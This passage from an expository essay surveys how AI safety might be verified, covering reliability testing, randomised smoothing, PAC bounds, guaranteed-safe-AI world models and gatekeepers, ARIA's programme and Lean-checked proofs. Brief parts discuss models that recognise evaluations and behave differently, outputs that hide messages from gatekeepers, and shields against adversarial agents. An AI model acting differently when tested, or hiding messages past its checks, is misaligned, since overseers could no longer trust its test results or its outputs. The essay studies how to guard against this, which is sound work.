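The limit depends on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their 10⁻⁹ level is only 1.32 years. They thought this of little use for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It is more encouraging for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown system. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least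 one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Looking back on their work two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that they had meant that the amount of testing needed depends on the claim and the level of confidence required. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

### Fixing faults and adding spare versions

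One way to seek a stronger result is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure had reached 1,054 units of running time after 130 failures. Reaching that point took 74,364 units of testing, about 70 times the estimated mean, compared with 22 times after the 40th failure. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to surface first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less.

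A repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out from the system's behaviour except another long run without failures. The problem is worse for a neural network, because retraining it to fix one error can change its answers elsewhere.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that the majority of versions produce. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers can measure the failure rate of each version and calculate the rate of joint failure from it.

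The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testing also can't establish independence at the level that matters. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Neural networks trained on similar data may also fail on the same inputs.

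### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses structure more successfully, because its mathematics requires no assumptions about how the network works. It addresses robustness, which random testing cannot settle because an attacker may find a harmful change that thousands of random changes missed.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a second, "smoothed" classifier from any image classifier. For a given image, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the original would most often give to copies with random noise added. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

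1. Run the original classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, say "dog".
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the answer is "dog". Fresh copies are necessary because the first batch was used to choose the label.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound, p, on the probability of "dog" under noise. They use 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, the smoothed classifier's label is "dog" for every image within a distance R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no certificate.

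Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "dog", then p is about 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.29. With σ = 0.25, R is about 0.57. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of distance 1 could alter one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by about 3% of that range each.

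The theorem holds because noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. If the classifier labels almost all noisy copies of one image "dog", it must also label most noisy copies of a slightly different image "dog". In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie on the side towards which the image moves. Moving the image by a distance d then reduces the probability of "dog" from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above ½ as long as d is less than R.

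The samples estimate one average, and the theorem turns it into a statement about every image in a region, including images that an attacker picks. Only the average is uncertain, and the probability that the procedure issues a wrong certificate is at most one in a thousand.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the images correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified to a distance of 0.5. More noise allows certification to larger distances but makes the images harder to recognise. The version that did best at a distance of 3 labelled 44% of the images correctly, and only 12% were both correct and certified to that distance.

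The number of samples also limits the distance. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the zero-failure formula gives a distance of only about 3.8σ. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, so the developer has to deploy the voting procedure as well as the network. Each guarantee covers one image, and the 49% figure is an estimate from 500 test images. Estimating the fraction of next year's photographs that would receive a certificate again requires ordinary sampling.

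### PAC verification

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee gives high confidence ("probably") that a property fails only with low probability ("approximately"). The 3/n bound is the simplest example, and more elaborate versions use the test results to choose which property to claim.

Suppose a car makes 3,000 simulated trips and its closest approach to a pedestrian is 2 metres. Then, at 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of trips from the same distribution will come closer than that. The 2-metre figure came from the tests, but the formula doesn't change when they supply only a single number like this. The result is more useful than a count of collisions because it includes a margin.

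A developer who chooses among more versions of a model needs more tests. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions on the same 3,000 tests and keeps one that passes them all. A version that fails slightly more than 0.1% of the time has almost a 5% chance of passing, so if all 1,000 versions fail at that rate, nearly 50 will pass by luck. To be 95% confident that whichever version passes fails no more than 0.1% of the time, the developer needs about 9,900 tests. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, but the developer has to count every version tried.

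Engineers also use samples to find an invariant set, a region of states that a robot or vehicle should not leave once inside. Unlike the loop invariant in the division proof, a PAC invariant set allows a small probability of leaving at each step. If that probability is 0.1%, the system may have a 63% chance of leaving within 1,000 steps, so a long journey needs a much tighter bound than a single movement.

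### Provable probabilistic safety

In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) want to combine proof and sampling for robots and self-driving cars. They consider it impractical to prove such systems safe in every scenario, and think simulation without guarantees is too likely to underestimate the risk. They aim to prove that the residual risk, the probability of failure across all the scenarios a system will meet, is below a threshold θ.

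They state the target as the verification question, with "the risk is below θ" as the specification. Proving that statement in an exact probabilistic model would be verification in the narrow sense. But if part of the argument relies on samples, the result holds only at some confidence level.

The threshold varies with the application. He and colleagues cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. By the 3/n rule, the robot would need to handle about 30,000 items without a failure, a test that a warehouse could run.

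For harder cases, researchers can divide the scenarios into a region that formal methods can prove safe and a remainder that testers sample. Suppose a proof covers 99% of a car's trips, and 3,000 tests drawn at random from the other 1% produce no failure. With about 95% confidence, the failure rate within that 1% is at most 0.1%, so the overall rate is at most one in 100,000. Without the proof, establishing the same bound would take about 300,000 tests with no failure.

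He and colleagues then require that four quantities add up to less than θ:

- the failure rate observed in simulation
- the sampling error, which more tests can reduce
- the effect of differences between the simulated system and the real one
- the effect of differences between the simulated surroundings and the real ones

Their analysis shows that proving part of the region safe reduces the sampling error but leaves the last two items unchanged. If a car's real brakes are weaker than its simulated ones, a million more simulated trips won't reduce the resulting error. He and colleagues suggest ways to estimate these differences, such as comparing simulated and real journeys, but concede that this is difficult. Their paper is a roadmap for such a proof. Putting the sources of error into one inequality is still useful, because it shows that a developer who reports only the first two has left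 something out.

### Tests that are not independent

In the 3/n bound, n is the number of independent tests, which may be small even in a large test set. A developer might test a language model on 3,000 prompts, made by rewording each of 30 questions 100 times. If the model always passes or fails all the rewordings of a question together, the developer has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%. If rewording a question sometimes changes the result, the correct bound lies between these figures. The developer can still give a guarantee, but only if they know how strongly the tests depend on one another.

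A separate problem is that failures in use may not be independent, so many can happen together even when a bound on the average failure rate holds. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of cars that all choose unsafe actions because they share a faulty decision-making system. A number of failures that would be tolerable if spread over a year may be disastrous if one unusual snowfall causes them all at once.

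### Use that differs from testing

The bound applies to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. If the mix of inputs changes, the failure rate can change a great deal even though the system hasn't. Such a change in inputs is called distribution shift, and *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a source of error distinct from the ordinary errors a model makes on familiar kinds of data.

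Suppose a car's vision system always fails in freezing fog and never fails otherwise, and the tests are drawn from images of which one in 10,000 shows freezing fog. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests include no freezing fog. If the car then moves to a region where one image in ten shows freezing fog, the system fails on 10% of images, a hundred times the certified limit.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the shift is bounded. If no kind of input becomes more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k. A bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5% when k is 5. In the fog example k is 1,000, so the bound becomes 100%, which any failure rate satisfies. If an attacker can choose inputs freely, k has no limit, although randomised smoothing still protects against small changes to an image it has certified.

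Finding k requires knowing both distributions. Littlewood and Strigini remarked in 1993 that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Developers of a general-purpose chatbot can sample past conversations, but people will ask it new things next year, partly because the chatbot has changed what they do.

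### An oracle that misses failures

Counting failures requires a test oracle that can detect them. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, 3,000 apparent passes support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. In general, if it detects a fraction c of failures, n apparent passes support a bound of 3/(cn). If the oracle never detects some type of failure, such as a plausible but false citation, the tests give no bound on failures of that type.

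Errors in the oracle, the program that checks the test results, matter more when the reliability claim is stronger. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubt then shifts to whether the oracle and the surrounding test software can be trusted. A billion simulated hours provide little evidence of reliability if a mistake in the oracle hides the failures. Human graders are little help at this scale because nobody can read a billion answers.

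### Systems that change, or recognise a test

Statistical evidence also assumes that the system in use is the one that passed. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who defends RAND's conclusion about test-driving but says the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Developers of learned systems often release updates, and Strigini and his colleagues say that the safety argument has to be made again after each one. They know of no effective solution that anyone has put into practice. Strictly, then, an update sets n back to zero. Earlier results still count as evidence if the change is small, but the 3/n formula does not take them into account.

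A system may also behave differently in a test than in use even if it has not been updated, as with the altered networks that Szász and colleagues built. Researchers have recently found that some language models can recognise when they are being evaluated, and may behave differently as a result.

For such a model, the clues that reveal a test are part of the input. A failure that happens only when those clues are absent will never appear in testing, however likely it is in use. Because the tests include no inputs without the clues, the factor k has no limit, and running more tests would not improve the bound on failures in use. Developers can make the tests harder to recognise, or they can sample from real use after release, but any failures they find that way will already have reached users.

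## Proving safety against a model of the world

Testing gives little evidence about conditions the tests didn't include. Some researchers therefore want to describe an AI system's surroundings mathematically and prove that the system is safe in every situation the description allows. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed this for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, and called it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI. A year later, a larger group including Seshia and Wing broadened the proposal and named it guaranteed safe AI.

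### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components.

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It has to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where possible it should overstate what might happen.
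- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. It should reflect how much risk society is willing to take, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier shows how well the AI satisfies the specification, given the world model. It issues a certificate that other people can check, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

In the verification question, the world model takes the place of E. For the division program, E only limited the inputs, but a world model also has to predict what happens after an output leaves the computer. Engineers can then write what McCarthy called perlocutionary specifications, such as a requirement that aircraft land safely.

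Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, though bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

The three components can be more or less rigorous, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each.

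| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models people wrote | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
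| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | An automated search for failures, based on outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and humans audited | The same search, also using internal states |
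| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

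"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. Verification in the narrow sense starts at level 9. The paper doesn't consider level 10 necessary, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no human could follow.

The lowest level of the scale, level 0, has no world model because nobody has written one, while the highest, level 5, has none because none is needed. The proof about the division program is close to level 5, since the quotient is right whatever happens outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, for instance by using strict models of sensors and looser models of people.

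### A brake that assumes the worst

A small example shows how an inaccurate world model can still support a valid proof. Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. If the brakes respond after t seconds and then reduce the speed by a metres per second each second, the car stops within

20t + 200/a metres

Today the delay before braking, t, is 0.2 seconds and the deceleration, a, is 7 m/s², so the car, travelling at 20 m/s, needs about 33 metres to stop. The engineers can't know these values in advance. Their model allows any t up to 0.5 and any a of at least 4, and gives no probabilities, so they plan for the worst case, in which the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres. They add a simple program that takes over from the AI and brakes before the obstacle comes within 60 metres.

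The car then stops in time in every case the model allows, including today's. The model's worst case is nearly double the real stopping distance, but the guarantee still holds because the real values of t and a lie within the model's limits. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and probably some things that can't. The interval method over-approximated the outputs of a neural network in the same way.

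Using a more accurate model can make the car less safe. If the engineers had used today's values, the car would start braking at 33 metres. On a wet road, where the braking deceleration a might be 5 m/s², it would need 44 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle.

Because the model is cautious, the car brakes 27 metres earlier than it has to, and the proof still doesn't cover ice. If a falls to 1 on ice, the car may need 210 metres to stop. If it started braking 60 metres from the obstacle, it would hit it at about 17 metres per second. The engineers could add ice to the model, but then the car would have to brake at 210 metres on dry days too. If they also allowed for complete brake failure, no braking distance would be long enough, so the car could never set off.

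Dalrymple and colleagues would monitor the model's assumptions during the drive, as Seshia and colleagues had proposed, and switch to a backup when an assumption fails. This works if the monitor detects the ice early enough, but 60 metres from the obstacle is too late.

They suggest treating people the same way, since a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may be out of reach. The model would list possible behaviours, and the proof would have to hold for each one. A broad set of behaviours can force the car to drive very slowly. Suppose a pedestrian may run at 3 metres per second in any direction, and the car's last chance to stop at full speed comes 60 metres before it reaches the pedestrian. The car would cover that distance in 3 seconds if it didn't brake, during which the pedestrian could run 9 metres, so it must slow down for anyone within 9 metres of its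 path. To pass someone standing 2 metres away, it would have to slow to about 1.3 metres per second, or walking pace.

Human drivers go faster because they assume that people on the pavement seldom jump into the road. A world model could include the same assumption, but somebody would need evidence for it.

### Must the model be exact?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, objected to the whole scheme in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. Smith made an earlier form of this objection in 1985.

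Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replies that the model has to be sound but needn't be exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature. She also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its designers could not easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they represented it with three extra springs, and the robot still beat most human opponents. This shows that a simplified model can be useful, but not that it can be sound, because, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on the error that the springs introduced.

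Hatfield-Dodds thought it laughable to expect over-approximations that are sound and still allow the system to do anything useful. The brake example suggests that whether this is possible depends on the surroundings. Engineers can put tight limits on how brakes behave, but the same approach makes a car nearly useless in a busy street.

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that nobody with a real guarantee would need a monitor. This seems mistaken, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. But the argument is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", which leaves out the condition.

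Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection about world models and offered three answers.

Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, which helps people who want to criticise them. But this doesn't show that a proof based on those assumptions is worth the effort.

Their second answer is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case an accurate model of the world must be possible. But an AI can succeed with one plan by correcting mistakes as it goes, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's model.

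The third is to include the model's uncertainty in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this bound to be 99% after 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which brings back the problems of statistical testing.

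For complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build the models, for example by writing them as programs that people can read. Machine learning already produces a different kind of "world model", which predicts what a camera will see next or where a vehicle will go. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that these models usually leave out the assumptions and limits that a safety argument needs. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility but be unable to show how the risk changes when visibility suddenly drops. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey, also concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through the system's memory, planning or actions. These findings support Ammann's distinction between accuracy and soundness, but they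 also mean that most of the models researchers know how to train are not the kind a proof needs.

Ammann also limits the claim by recommending the approach for scientifically well-understood areas, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds finds this frustrating because advocates talk about well-understood areas when asked if the method is feasible, but about powerful general AI when explaining why the world needs it.

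### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Another critic, Andrew Dickson, doubts that anyone can model the most important threats, because those threats involve human bodies, minds and societies. Dickson's example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

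Even with the right laws, a model needs data about the starting conditions. Researchers at Google who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. For misinformation, it isn't even clear whose brain to model, since a chatbot's answer may end up in an email or a political speech. The specification would also be hard to write, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

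Steve Omohundro, co-author of the 2023 paper, answers that engineers can design systems with proof in mind, so they don't have to verify whatever they find in the world. Programmers get around the halting problem in a similar way, by writing programs that come with a proof that they stop.

The main device in this plan is a gatekeeper, a small verified program between the AI and whatever the AI controls. Omohundro argues that if people can state coarse but precise safety criteria, gatekeepers can enforce them. The AI can be arbitrarily complicated, but it must supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper carries out the action only if the proof is valid. This avoids another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that nobody can reason about billions of weights. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, and says the guarantees don't depend on analysing them.

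An approved output might still contain a hidden message or serve some purpose of the AI's own. To prevent this, Ammann proposes proving that only one output satisfies the specification, just as a division problem has only one correct quotient and remainder. The AI can then only give that output or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have only one acceptable answer, so a weaker version limits how much choice the AI has.

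Omohundro's reply works well for machines that engineers build, but less well for their effects on everything else. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but they would need a model of somebody else's database to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in it. Omohundro later described the aim as protecting infrastructure, such as software and hardware, from attacks by AI. This is more achievable than controlling an artificial general intelligence, though it would not cover harms that bypass the protected systems.

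Omohundro also claims that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. The theorem guarantees a proof only of what follows logically from a given set of axioms. Somebody still has to find axioms that correctly describe the system and its surroundings, and Dickson doubts this step.

A buyer also needs a way to tell whether a proof applies to the actual machine being bought, which might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Dickson thinks only intensive and continuous inspection could settle this. Ammann suggests combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware, and accepts that people would then have to trust the hardware.

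### The DNA-synthesis dispute

Laboratories use DNA-synthesis machines to make genetic material to order, and someone might use one to make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that such machines should not run without a proof of safety, and that an AI designing biochemicals should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans.

Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine would have to prove each sequence harmless, and estimated that doing so would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds said that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown and that the calculations would involve quantum chemistry.

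Dickson quantified the same objection. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one cell, and the researchers chose an unusually simple cell to make it feasible.

Omohundro replied that the critics had misunderstood the proposal. A biosafety board would draw up a whitelist of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper would check that each order was on it. Engineers would have to prove only that the machine can't make anything else, even if someone tampers with it, and not how DNA affects people.

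This version is much more plausible. Checking a sequence against a list is easy to specify, and the hard part is securing the machine. The board decides which sequences are harmless, so the proof no longer depends on a model of the human body. But if the board approves a harmful sequence, or two harmless ones that a customer can join into something dangerous, the machine will make them and the proof will still be valid. Researchers would also have to wait for approval whenever they wanted a new sequence.

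The critics had some basis for their reading, since the 2023 paper did call for designs that were provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues include both versions. They list machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier early projects, but one of their longer examples is an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Its world model describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease, which is the kind of model Dickson thinks is out of reach.

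Ammann proposes an intermediate approach that replaces a simulation of the whole body with many small ones, each covering a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and confirm that none would let the virus in. This is an over-approximation, and Ammann notes that it would also forbid some useful gene therapies. Each small simulation would still have to be sound, and the method doesn't cover dangers other than infection, such as toxins. Ammann presents it as part of a larger defence against pandemics that is too hard for current technology.

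### Vaporware and a bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI vaporware and asked for a working demonstration instead of more papers. A defender replied that this was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old. The defender added that nobody had promised large projects for 2024 and that publicly funded projects would soon test the idea.

In response to Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds had already proposed a bet about a mechanical lock with a formal proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, no such design exists or fewer than three copies of the lock have been made. The other side wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. The first deadline is still a few weeks away.

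Even proving that a lock can't be picked requires a specification and a model of the attacker. Another reader asked what would count as picking the lock, and suggested that a purpose-built device should probably count, but not a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket.

In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states that the existing science of trustworthy AI does not fully cover all the risks. It recommends several layers of defence, including risk assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. Dalrymple and Tegmark both contributed, but the document's definition of "verification" is broader than proof. It covers "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, so a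 well-argued report on some tests could qualify.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the approach was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started in 2024 at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He planned to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, train AI to use them, and then apply both to physical systems such as energy grids. ARIA (2024) announced a first call for proposals worth £3.5 million. The programme was also meant to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

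ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled the part about training AI because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably learn the necessary skills anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected none of the applicants. ARIA put the £18 million set aside for that work into the tools.

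The agency then cancelled the second phase of the physical applications, which had aimed to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had since proved false. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

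Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the revised plan in May 2026. The plan gives priority to cybersecurity and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. One goal Dalrymple had suggested is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The plan builds on HACMS, an American military programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood testers' sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter.

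The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its results so far are mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and began working with companies. ARIA gives no figures for the safety or performance of any resulting system. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that by September 2026 several of the theoretical projects had closed, others were continuing, and the agency was still inviting teams to build verified components for cybersecurity.

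The change of plan doesn't show that world models failed, since ARIA cancelled the second phase for other reasons and still hopes to return to physical systems. But the change has postponed the test that would have answered the critics. A verified firewall would be valuable, but most of its behaviour depends on software and network messages that engineers can describe exactly, so it would provide little evidence about whether anyone can write a useful, sound model of a hospital or a city street.

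### Guarantees computed from logs

Most of the published numbers come from narrower projects. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports results for AI that writes programs together with proofs that they meet a formal specification. The AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. This supports the hope that AI will make proofs easier to produce, but the tasks concern code and do not require a model of the world.

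*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) describes a gate that accepts or rejects changes to an AI system. The gate uses a proved limit on how much the system's behaviour can change when its parameters move by a given distance, and accepts only changes small enough to stay within that limit. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, it accepted 79% of the training steps with no detected safety violations. On a small controller, 18 other gates, most of them trained classifiers, all failed the study's criteria. The result shows that a strict gate can accept most changes, but not that the original behaviour was safe in the world.

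*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (October 2026) presents a theorem that comes closer to the original idea. It concerns AI agents that act through a "shield", which permits some actions and blocks others. The world model comes from logs of earlier actions and their outcomes. For each situation and action, the model contains a set of possible outcomes and allows for uncertainty about their probabilities.

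From this model and the shield's rules, a program calculates V̄, an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The theorem states that, with a chosen level of confidence,

V(any AI behind the shield) ≤ V(worst possible AI behind the shield) ≤ V̄

where V is the true probability of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose the logs show that no permitted action has more than a one in 100,000 chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. The risk over 1,000 actions is then at most 1%, even if the AI is trying to cause harm. A company could replace the AI with a newer one without repeating the calculation, because the limit covers every AI that the shield could contain.

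That solves one problem with statistical testing, which has to start over with each new version of the system. The guarantee is still statistical, because an unlucky set of logs could make V̄ too low. It also assumes that the set of possible outcomes includes everything that can happen, and that the recorded situation contains nearly everything that affects what happens next. If the logs don't record whether a file has a backup, for example, deleting the only copy looks the same as deleting a spare one.

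## Checking each output instead of the system

The calculation of the limit V̄ doesn't depend on how the AI behind the shield works. Some researchers apply the same idea to every kind of output. They think nobody has to verify a learned system if a trusted program checks everything it produces and discards whatever fails. Rushby's balance check on loading plans works this way.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

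One way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051 is to try dividing it by each prime in order (2, 3, 5 and so on), which succeeds on the 23rd, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get longer, and some encryption methods depend on it. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a textbook, a guess or a neural network.

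The factors serve as a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. If a program reports that a puzzle has no solution, there is no solution to check, so the certificate has to be a proof. A proof may be very long, but each step is simple. For each line, the checker looks up the rule and the earlier lines that it cites, and confirms that the rule gives that line. This check doesn't depend on why the author chose the step.

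In a proof assistant, the software in which people write formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step, and the rest of the software only proposes steps. A fault in a tool that searches for proofs can therefore waste time, but it can't make the kernel accept a bad proof. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) traces this design to two early systems, Stanford LCF and Edinburgh LCF.

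McCarthy's point that trust can rest on the checker applies equally when a language model writes the proof. People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms, the computer that runs the check and their own reading of the statement being proved.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer's question had exposed a gap in an earlier version. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a version of the proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that they took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. A companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only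 mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents worked on a platform that checked each theorem's proof separately and assumed any other theorems the proof used. A theorem could therefore be marked "proved" before the whole argument had been checked, so the team did further checks.

1. They recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
2. They built everything as a single project. The build fails if a proof is missing or if the final theorem relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
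3. They ran a tool called comparator, which confirmed that the theorem matched a separate reference statement and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel.
4. They ran nanoda, a second kernel that other programmers had written independently, and it accepted the proof too.

A clean build takes just under six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Finding the proof took about 45 times as long, not counting the hardware that ran the model.

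Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a human project to formalise the same theorem. He compiled the code and ran comparator himself, as he describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog. He says mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from the result about the theorem, which he was already 99.9% sure of, but a great deal about what AI can now formalise.

The kernels verified this proof but not Claude. About an hour and a half before the end of the run, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The lemma was false because the agent that approved it had cancelled a term where the rules don't allow it. Mistakes like this waste time, but a sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false lemma.

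The classification of finite simple groups was much harder for people to review. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of these groups is complete runs to roughly 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

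The work exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more serious discrepancies that the team had to resolve. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for it and took a different route. The mechanical check found problems that had apparently gone unnoticed for decades in the social process that De Millo and colleagues relied on.

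Understanding what the kernel has proved takes more reading for the classification than for Fermat's theorem, because the statement has to define sixteen infinite families of groups "of Lie type" and 26 exceptional groups, among others. Someone must confirm that these are the groups mathematicians mean.

### Faults in the checker

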